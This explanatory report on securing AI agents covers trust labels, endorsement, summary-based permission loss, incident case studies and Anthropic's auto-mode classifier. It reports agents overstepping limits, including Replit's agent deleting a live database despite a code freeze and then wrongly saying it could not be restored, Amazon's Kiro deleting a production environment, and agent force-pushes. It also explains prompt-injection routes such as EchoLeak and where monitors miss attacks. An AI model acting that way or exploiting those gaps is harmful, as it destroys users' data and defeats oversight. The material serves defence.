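A CaMeL program has to provide in advance for what the invoice might contain. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead lets the model decide its next step after each result. It hides untrusted results from the model to keep them from influencing those decisions.

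When a tool returns data, the software compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. If adding the field would lower the conversation's label, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward an invoice to a clerk. It can also have an isolated second model answer a question about the contents, or read the variable itself, which lowers the conversation's label. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the firm's policy.

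The guarantee is that a consequential call goes through only if trusted data led to it, assuming the labels are correct and the user, the system message and the tool descriptions can be trusted. A policy can also require trusted arguments, or accept some untrusted ones. For instance, it might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the message's text to quote a web page.

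FIDES also restricts where confidential data can go, but it tracks only direct flows. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects after reading anything secret.

The team tested FIDES with GPT-4o on all four AgentDojo environments. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These figures leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but the team did not, such as attempts the policy blocked. By AgentDojo's scoring, 3 attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks.

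Since the checks stopped the attacks for both agents, the advantage of FIDES lies in how much work it can still do:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy allows many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

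Better models won't recover every lost task. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the gate is designed to block the resulting transfer. Paying a supplier's bill from an emailed invoice is much the same task.

The perfect security score also depends on how the team chose its labels. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A payables firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labels the supplier's name or the subject line as trusted, FIDES will treat any malicious instructions there as trusted too.

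### When nearly everything is untrusted

The basic agent's drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks shows what happens when labels spread. Once the model reads one untrusted message, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. Suppose one item in ten that the payables assistant reads comes from outside, and it reads 20 items before proposing a payment. If the items are independent, the chance that all of them are trusted is:

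$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The gate would therefore stop about 88% of payments, most of them legitimate. A firm would then be tempted to switch the gate off or label the mailbox as trusted.

Labelling smaller pieces of data slows the spread of untrusted labels. An email's date may come from the firm's own server while its body comes from a stranger, so labelling each field separately lets the assistant sort messages by date without losing its trusted label. Hiding fields in variables limits the spread further because the planner never reads them. Costa and colleagues also describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify which messages influenced a model's answer and generate the answer again from those alone. If an untrusted message didn't influence the answer, the new answer can have a more trusted label.

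Programming languages offer another way to keep the labels narrow. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions as a program, which a type checker must accept before it runs. In the paper's example, an agent compiles a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a computer-science database. The function that writes to the file accepts only a "trusted entry", which the agent can get only by fetching it from DBLP. The agent can read, sort and compare anything, but it can't save an entry it made up.

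A payment function could likewise accept only account numbers fetched from the supplier register. The assistant could then read a hostile invoice without being able to pay an account that isn't in the register. It could still pay the wrong supplier, because the type shows where the number came from, not whether the firm owes that supplier anything. Zhou and colleagues report that their method completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across a range of models.

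### Endorsement that becomes routine

Every blocked payment creates pressure to endorse an input, which gives tired reviewers more work. If a clerk approves bank details without checking them, the details still receive a higher trust label, and later steps treat them as checked. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation prompts also give fraudsters another person to deceive.

The remedy is for software to carry out most endorsements and for each one to be narrow. In Santos-Grueiro's system, a model may suggest a value from an untrusted document, but trusted code has to validate it for a particular field. A file path taken from an error log can determine which file the agent opens, but the same log can't set the field recording a manager's approval of the change. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro observed no untrusted value getting past these checks, and the agent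 safely completed 231 of the tasks. The checks establish only whether a source had the authority to set a field, not whether the agent's work was any good.

Another way to limit an endorsement is to limit the possible answers. FIDES can force its isolated model to reply with yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so an attacker who fully controls a choice among eight invoice categories gets three bits:

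$$\log_2 8 = 3$$

That limit is sensible when the answer only decides which clerk sees the invoice, but poor when the question is whether a manager has approved a payment of 500,000, because a single false "yes" releases the money. The size of an answer limits how much the attacker can communicate, but the harm depends on what the firm does with the answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

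Randori's model writes its endorsements into the plan before it reads any outside data, so nothing in an invoice can lead it to add one. It first tests the plan in a simulated bank, so that error messages from real data don't influence the final version. Without endorsements, Randori's completion rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus. Both drops are well within the margin of error for 16 tasks.

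Endorsement also weakens what the LLMbda proof guarantees. Once a program contains an endorsement, the theorem still guarantees that the endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but it no longer guarantees that untrusted data has no influence on trusted results. For example, it wouldn't rule out a payment to a thief whose account number Randori had wrongly endorsed. The main danger for a payables office is a misdirected payment, so its security depends on the quality of the check against the register.

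### Labels lost in summaries

Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read at once, so agent software has a model summarize the earlier part. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The software inserted every summary as a user message, so text from documents, tools or attackers ended up in the place meant for the user's own words.

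This undermines safeguards that take their authority from the user. Progent, for example, reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the agent may make. In one test, the user had already said which account the rent should go to, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as fact. The software summarised the conversation, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions that Progent derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. This never happened when Progent worked from the user's own words.

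Progent normally writes its list once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request, because the agent finished 68% of later tasks that way and only 12% with the fixed list. The failure therefore affects their modified version of Progent, but a long-running assistant would need a similar modification.

Even when the summariser was told to leave out account numbers, the attacker's transfer was still allowed in 41% of banking runs, because a permission that doesn't specify a recipient can allow a payment to anyone. Fei and colleagues instead attach a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carry the message forward word for word. The agent still reads the summary, but the software that grants permissions reads only the tagged messages and denies everything if any are missing or altered. No attack succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs with this fix.

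It helps less when the user leaves the details to a document, as in "pay the attached invoice". That request contains no account number to protect, so the firm still has to check the invoice against the register.

Tools can also lose labels. A program that converts a PDF to text may return the words without any record of where they came from. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't rely on every tool to pass labels on. Its system records which data went into and came out of each step. Just before each tool call, it searches this record for paths from untrusted or confidential data. It can recognise confidential text that the agent has re-encoded in one of several standard ways, but it can miss text that a model has paraphrased, translated or split up.

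### False content that gives no instructions

An invoice with no hidden commands can still cause a loss if it states the wrong account number. Wallace and colleagues train a model not to obey instructions on a web page, but the model is still meant to use the facts there. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the best summarisers flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged a false account number, because a genuine notice contains an account number too.

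Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text and has no separate record of who wrote it:

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $p_L$ is the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate document, and $p_A$ is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they look alike and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forgeries. This limit applies to every model, though a better model can get closer to it.

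A source label supplies some of the missing information, but only about who wrote the document. An honest supplier can mistype an account number, and a clerk can enter a wrong one in the trusted ledger, so fully trusted inputs can also cause harm. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracking what agents do, distinguishes influence from support for this reason. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. To decide whether a claim is true, the firm has to compare it with something independent, such as the register, a purchase order or a phone call.

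An advisory system may make no tool calls that a gate could block. FIDES, as tested, doesn't check the agent's replies to its user, although Costa and colleagues say it could. Their tests also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer. If an assistant tells a clerk which account to pay and she makes the payment herself, the label is useful only if she sees it.

### How much tracking adds

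*PACE* both tracks data and checks actions, which allows a rare comparison of the two. One part looks for paths from untrusted or confidential data to an unsafe action. The other compares the action's concrete effects, such as who receives a payment, with what the user asked for. Li and colleagues tested the combination on eight benchmarks with three model families. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an agent with no defence.

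When Li and colleagues removed the parts of their system one at a time, across 1,167 paired cases, they found that most of the security came from checking effects. This is evidence against relying on tracking alone, but the test probably understates what tracking can do. The version they tested can restore a call that the path check has blocked, so their formal guarantee, which requires the block to stand, doesn't cover it. The effect check also relies on source trust, because it takes permissions only from the user's authenticated request and never from text that a model or a web page supplied.

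The benchmarks are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues catalogue 25 sets of tests and find none that follows data from its source, through tools and memory, to a final action. They also note that much of the work on enforcing labels while an agent runs, including FIDES, had not yet been peer reviewed. A payables firm would learn more by replaying a few months of its own invoices, with some account numbers altered, and counting how many altered invoices the gate catches and how many genuine payments it holds up.

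## Incidents that one approach catches and the other misses

Companies rarely publish tests on their own records, so incidents are some of the best public evidence of how these policies would work outside a benchmark. Five incidents are documented well enough to compare pure source grading with pure consequence grading, which judges each action by its possible harm. Three involve language models. The other two are a fraud on a finance employee and a government debt programme, where managers could have used the same policies. Holding an action would only have given someone a chance to notice the problem.

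### Two agents that deleted too much

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had ignored an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval.

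The published accounts don't mention any hostile text. The agent was working for the account's owner on his own project, so source grading would have allowed the deletion. A stricter version could have checked whether the user had authorised the deletion, and the freeze would have shown that he hadn't. But that check requires identifying what a step does, so the stricter version would already be grading actions as well as sources.

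Consequence grading would have held the deletion if the gate's input had identified which database the command would reach. Developers routinely delete test data, but the same command can be disastrous in a live database. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted live data while working in development, which he said "should never be possible". He said Replit had started separating test and live databases automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but can't touch live code.

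The incident also shows why a gate shouldn't rely on an agent's opinion about reversibility. The agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that the rollback worked. The agent's mistake made the harm look worse than it was, but if an agent wrongly said that a backup existed, the gate could put a permanent deletion in a low tier. A firm should base the tier on its own tests of whether it can restore the data.

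The AWS interruption of December 2025 is harder to judge because the Financial Times and Amazon disagree about its cause and scale. Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour disruption. The sources said Kiro had an operator's permissions and that no second person approved the change.

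Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says this could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to a statement in The Decoder (2026), the event was brief and occurred in mainland China. Amazon denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

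Source grading would have let the change through on either account of the incident, since a trusted engineer was using the company's own tool. Consequence grading would probably have held it, because deleting a production environment is serious whoever does it. Amazon's point that a person could have made the same mistake supports grading the action.

The approval would have had to come from someone other than the engineer, though. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but an engineer who wants a problem fixed is a poor judge of the agent's plan. Amazon now requires peer review, which addresses this, but The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

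A gate could also misclassify the action because the word "recreate" makes it sound reversible. An environment that takes 13 hours to rebuild is recoverable, but its users have no service in the meantime, so a useful measure of reversibility has to include recovery time. Still, a firm might reasonably put Cost Explorer in a low tier. If Amazon is right about the incident's scale, holding every similar change for review might be a greater burden than an occasional interruption to a spending dashboard.

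### The faked colleagues at Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, describes the fraud without naming the firm. A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer emailed the employee about confidential transactions and invited him to a video conference. The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage of the officer, so the employee did not really interact with anyone in it. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent more payment instructions by instant message.

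A senior police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said that every participant except the victim was fake. Fortune (2024) reports that the victim was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. According to the South China Morning Post, he made 15 transfers to five accounts over a week and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

Source grading misses this fraud if staff trust an instruction because they recognise the officer's face and voice. If the firm instead labels messages by the channel they came through, the original email should count as untrusted. Arup said in Dezeen that nobody had compromised its internal systems, which suggests that the email didn't come from the officer's real account. The call wasn't independent confirmation of the email, because the same fraudster had arranged both.

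Consequence grading had a better chance of catching the fraud. The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each, so almost any sensible threshold would have triggered a review. It isn't clear what approvals Arup already required. A second approver would have helped only if they checked the request independently, since someone who watched the same recording would probably have believed it too.

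A review threshold also has to be lower than the amounts fraudsters request. In May 2024, a fake chief financial officer on a similar video call asked an employee of a trading company for almost HK$4 million. A threshold of HK$5 million would have held Arup's average transfer for review, but not a transfer of this size.

### EchoLeak and the risk of reading

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve and expose private material without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

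This time source grading does better. The email came from outside, so a gate that gave the email only its sender's privileges would have blocked the search it prompted of the company's files. But an office assistant reads outside email all day, so the spread of untrusted labels would make it much less useful.

A gate that grades each type of action would probably have missed the leak, because searching a mailbox, opening a document and writing an answer are all ordinary steps that don't pay anyone or delete anything. Shi and colleagues' rubric does count confidentiality, so it could put reading a sensitive file in a high tier. But if a company required approval each time the assistant read such a file, staff would have to approve many of the searches the company bought it to do.

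Experts also disagreed about the flaw's severity. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both used the same published scoring system and described a leak that required no special privileges or user action. A firm that sent only critical risks to its senior reviewers would have sent them this flaw if it relied on Microsoft's rating, but not if it relied on the database's.

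The location of the gate also matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. For a hosted assistant, the provider may be the only party able to stop data from leaving, though the customer can still limit which files the assistant can reach.

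### Robodebt's small decisions

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefit overpayments. It used simple arithmetic instead of a language model, and it wrongly claimed debts from several hundred thousand people.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the gap. Anyone who didn't could receive a demand for repayment.

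Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The software divides her A$13,000 across all 26 fortnights:

$$\frac{13{,}000}{26} = 500$$

She now appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she seems to owe A$200 for each fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty. (The earnings and the benefit rule are invented.)

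*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's July 2023 findings on Robodebt. Before Robodebt, the department used mismatches with tax records to select about 20,000 files a year for an officer to investigate. In September 2016 it moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected income averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

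The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Source grading would have approved every Robodebt notice, because the income data came from employers through the tax office. The yearly totals could be accurate without showing what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The old process treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, while Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt unless the person disproved it. A label that marks tax data as trusted doesn't distinguish between these uses. A narrower endorsement might, by marking the figure as reliable for annual but not fortnightly income.

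Grading each notice by consequence would probably have failed too. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) gives a total of at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful claims against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. That amount is small for a national agency but large for someone on benefits. An official could also call the notice reversible because the recipient could dispute it. The Royal Commission heard of families who received demands at Christmas and of a young man's suicide.

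An assessment of the whole programme, like the one Canada requires, would have had a better chance of catching the problem, but only if officials described the programme honestly. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that the scheme needed no new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues during the drafting and that in 2017 another misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. An assessor who received only the Cabinet proposal could have put the scheme in far too low a tier.

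### Harm that trusted sources cause

The simplest weakness of source grading is that it misses **honest errors** by trusted sources. A competent engineer can use a role with the wrong permissions, and an agency can draw a bad conclusion from good data. The best remedy is to check the proposed action against a record that the person or system proposing it didn't produce. This is cheap for a payables office that already has a supplier register. It would have been expensive for Robodebt, because officers would have had to ask employers for detailed pay records. The department expected to save money largely by removing that work, so restoring it would have used up much of the saving.

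**Excess initiative** occurs when an agent does more than the user wanted, as in Replit's case. Telling the agent to stop wasn't enough, so the limit has to be in the software. A firm can give an agent access only to the systems a task requires and make that access expire when the task ends. Engineers will then sometimes have to wait for extra permissions during an emergency. Suppose a firm has ten outages a year and each lasts 15 minutes longer because an engineer must find a second approver:

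$$10 \times 15 = 150 \text{ minutes a year}$$

If the rule prevents one 13-hour interruption every five years, it saves 156 minutes a year, which barely covers the delay. The rule is much more attractive if it also protects data that the firm can't restore. These figures, apart from the 13 hours, are invented, but they show why a firm shouldn't apply the same restriction to every system.

**Stale documents** keep their trusted label after they stop being true. For example, an outdated wiki page contributed to one of Amazon's incidents in March 2026. A firm can stop trusting a document if its owner doesn't confirm by a set date that it is still accurate. If a payables office has 600 wiki pages and each takes ten minutes to check, each quarterly review takes 100 hours. It would be more sensible to review only the pages that affect payments or access, and to put a visible warning about age on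 the rest. Owners may still confirm pages without reading them.

Approvals can also become outdated. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's rules met the legal requirements, and ministers relied on that report for years. Meanwhile, members of a review tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the programmes that followed, so about four-fifths came after the first wave of public criticism. An approval should therefore lapse when serious contrary evidence appears, even if its scheduled review is a year away. The drawback is that opponents may produce weak objections to reopen it.

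**Impersonation** defeats a source rule that relies on appearance. The remedy is authentication, which means confirming that a message comes from the person named on it. The Hong Kong Government recommends asking a caller to turn their head, testing them with questions, and phoning to verify a request for money. The first two checks would probably have exposed the pre-recorded video used against Arup, but a convincing live fake might pass them. Phoning a number the firm already holds doesn't depend on anyone spotting the fake.

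If 40 payments a day need a five-minute call, the firm spends 200 minutes a day on the phone. It can reduce this by calling only about new accounts and unusual requests. These calls should be compulsory, because a junior employee may not feel able to question a chief financial officer who has asked for secrecy. Authentication does not protect the firm when the real officer is mistaken or dishonest.

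### Harm that looks minor at the gate

Preventing **leaks through reading** requires tiers based on the sensitivity of the data. A payables assistant might read invoices freely but need permission to open payroll records. Someone has to classify the files first, and mailboxes often mix trivial and sensitive material. Software can do much of this work, but at 99% accuracy it would still misclassify 2,000 of 200,000 files. To avoid many of the approvals, the firm can instead let the assistant read a sensitive file and then restrict where it can send anything. This offers little protection if the firm misses a route by which data can leave.

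The gate can catch **harm built from small steps** only if it scores the sequence of actions. The danger in EchoLeak came from combining outside text, access to private data and a way to send that data out. A gate could hold an outgoing message for review whenever the same session contains the other two. But ordinary work often has the same pattern. To tell a supplier when an invoice will be paid, the payables assistant reads the supplier's email, checks the ledger and sends a reply. If it writes 300 such replies a day and a person spends one minute on each, review takes five hours a day.

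The firm could narrow the rule so that the gate lets the assistant send a supplier only that supplier's own records and holds anything else. The gate then needs data on whom each record concerns. It also has to store earlier steps for long enough, since a thief can change an account number on Monday and wait until Friday for the payment. System dependency, the property that Shang and colleagues use for actions that affect later work, helps identify which steps to store.

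**Mass repetition** needs limits on totals and rates. For fraud, a limit's effect depends heavily on which payments it adds together. Suppose Arup had required an independent check once payments to any new account exceeded HK$20 million in a week, and that all five accounts were new and the 15 transfers were equal. One transfer of HK$13.3 million to each account would have passed, for a loss of about HK$67 million. Had the same limit applied to all new accounts combined, only the first transfer would have passed. The stricter limit would also hold legitimate payments whenever the firm took on several large suppliers at once.

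Robodebt needed a limit on growth. The department could have stayed at 1,000 people until officers had checked a random sample against actual pay records. If only 5% of the debts were wrong, the chance that a sample of 100 would contain at least one wrong debt is:

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

One hundred files is only 0.5% of the manual reviews the department used to do each year. Reviewing them would have slowed the launch, and officials would have had to act on what they found. The Royal Commission found that the department had gone ahead without properly evaluating its pilot.

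The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publishing the rules and algorithms behind them, and having a body to audit them. Publishing the rules could have helped outsiders find the shared error, because Robodebt's debt notices didn't explain the calculation. It may also help some people get around a rule, which is a bigger problem for a fraud detector than for a formula that calculates what someone owes.

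**Advice that a person carries out** can pass a gate unchecked. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data. A gate on the agent's commands would not have blocked that statement, but a user who believed it might have abandoned data he could restore. The firm can instead put the check where the person acts, such as in the payment system, so that it applies whether an assistant or a clerk enters the account number. This slows down people who aren't using AI, and it doesn't cover decisions made outside the firm's software. For those, the assistant should show the source of its advice next to the advice, although busy staff may ignore the source.

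### The five incidents under both tests

These judgements were made in hindsight, when it is easy to put an action that caused a disaster in a serious tier. The incidents also don't show how many harmless actions the same rule would have stopped. People report failures more readily than near misses, so five well-known cases can't show which kind of failure is most common.

Some of the facts are also uncertain. Amazon disputes the Financial Times's account, and nobody has reported any real victims of EchoLeak. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that Copilot may have failed to recognise the malicious instructions, or recognised them and complied anyway. Investigators would need records such as Copilot's documentation and change logs to identify the cause more precisely. The table applies each policy to one action at a time.

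| Incident | Source grading | Consequence grading | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit, July 2025** | Misses it: the agent was working for the account's owner | Catches it: deleting live data is serious | Whether the gate can tell live data from test data |
| **AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025** | Misses it: a trusted engineer used a company tool | Probably catches it: the change deleted a production environment | Whether the firm grades the type of action or the importance of the service |
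| **Arup, January 2024** | Misses it if staff trust a face; catches it if they verify the channel | Catches it: the transfers were very large | Whether the reviewer contacts the real officer independently |
| **EchoLeak, 2025** | Catches it: an outsider's email prompted the search | Probably misses it: each step looked routine | Whether the tiers account for sensitive data and where it goes |
| **Robodebt, 2015 to 2020** | Misses it: the data came from the tax office | Misses it: each debt was small for the agency | Whether someone honestly assesses the whole programme |

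## Checking each action before it runs

Measuring how much harmless work a gate holds up requires running it on ordinary actions and counting the ones it wrongly blocks. Anthropic has done this for the auto mode of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a second model checks the riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic has published how often this check lets through calls it should block and how often it blocks harmless ones.

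Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The post warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Some users avoid the prompts altogether, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

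Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on several paid plans in August. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### The path of a tool call

Many tool calls never reach the checking model. Claude Code runs read-only tools, such as file reads and text searches, without a check because they can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, since the programmer can review those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Users can add rules that allow other commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

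Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the call. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and file changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the first step, so Anthropic doesn't have to run the longer reasoning on them.

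The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default block rules, which work much like a top consequence tier. They cover irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, switching off logging, and changing shared systems. A user's request can lift many of these blocks. The rules also depend on where data is going, and by default everything outside the current project counts as external.

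When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry, which is less disruptive than a supplier payment sitting in a queue until somebody reviews it.

A separate screen scans files, web pages and command output for text meant to take control of the agent before the agent reads them. It leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and return to what the user asked for.

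Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a second agent, which then gets its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. A classifier that checks only the second agent would mistake those instructions for the user's, so every task would seem authorised. Fei and colleagues found the same confusion in automatic summaries. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the user's request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the results come back, in case the second agent has been hijacked by something it read.

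### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion.

The classifier isn't shown tool results because that is where an attacker's text usually enters. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an outsider and that the user didn't ask for this. It can therefore block the action without recognizing the injection.

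Anthropic tried giving the classifier more and less to read:

| What the classifier receives | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's messages and tool results | Worse at judging overreaching actions |

Anthropic gives no figures for the rejected versions, so the size of the differences is unknown. It suspects the fullest version did worse because a long transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence.

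The classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. It would be a serious gap in the payables office, where a clerk might say "pay the print invoice" and the assistant might propose sending 8,400 to some account. The classifier couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier register or the emailed PDF, whereas an integrity label would have recorded the source.

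Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes one of the company's rules for working around this gap, which applies to commands that delete a whole folder. The classifier blocks such a command if it uses a placeholder variable instead of the folder's name, because the variable's value may have come from earlier output that the classifier never received. The agent can try again with the actual name written out. The classifier can then check what the agent is about to delete, but not why the agent chose that folder.

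By August, Anthropic was also giving the classifier selected facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts give the classifier some of the context it was missing without exposing it to everything the agent has read.

### Misses and false blocks in March 2026

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. The false-block rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. One miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which the agent did more than the user had authorised. The other comes from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

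| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step prevents about 810 false blocks per 10,000 calls, but it lets through more of the actions the gate should block. Anthropic chose a gate that rarely interrupts people, and a firm with more to lose from a single mistake could reasonably choose a stricter one.

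The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic needed real sessions in which the agent had tried something dangerous. Anthropic found them by looking for actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

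Even a low false-block rate can produce more false blocks than correct ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calls overreach, which is an invented figure. At Anthropic's rates, the gate would catch about 17 and miss about 3, and the number of harmless calls it blocked would be:

$$9{,}980 \times 0.004 \approx 40$$

About 70% of all blocks would then be false positives. If Claude Code sent every block to the user, most of those prompts would again be about harmless actions, which is one reason to let the agent try another approach first.

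### Danger and permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy's history. The request concerns the code change, but it doesn't mention overwriting anything. The classifier also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

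A consequence tier rates how dangerous an action is, not whether it is authorised. Deleting a database is dangerous even if the owner wants it gone, and reading a colleague's harmless notes may still be unauthorised. To judge authorisation, a gate has to infer what the user meant from instructions that are often vague because people expect the agent to fill in the details.

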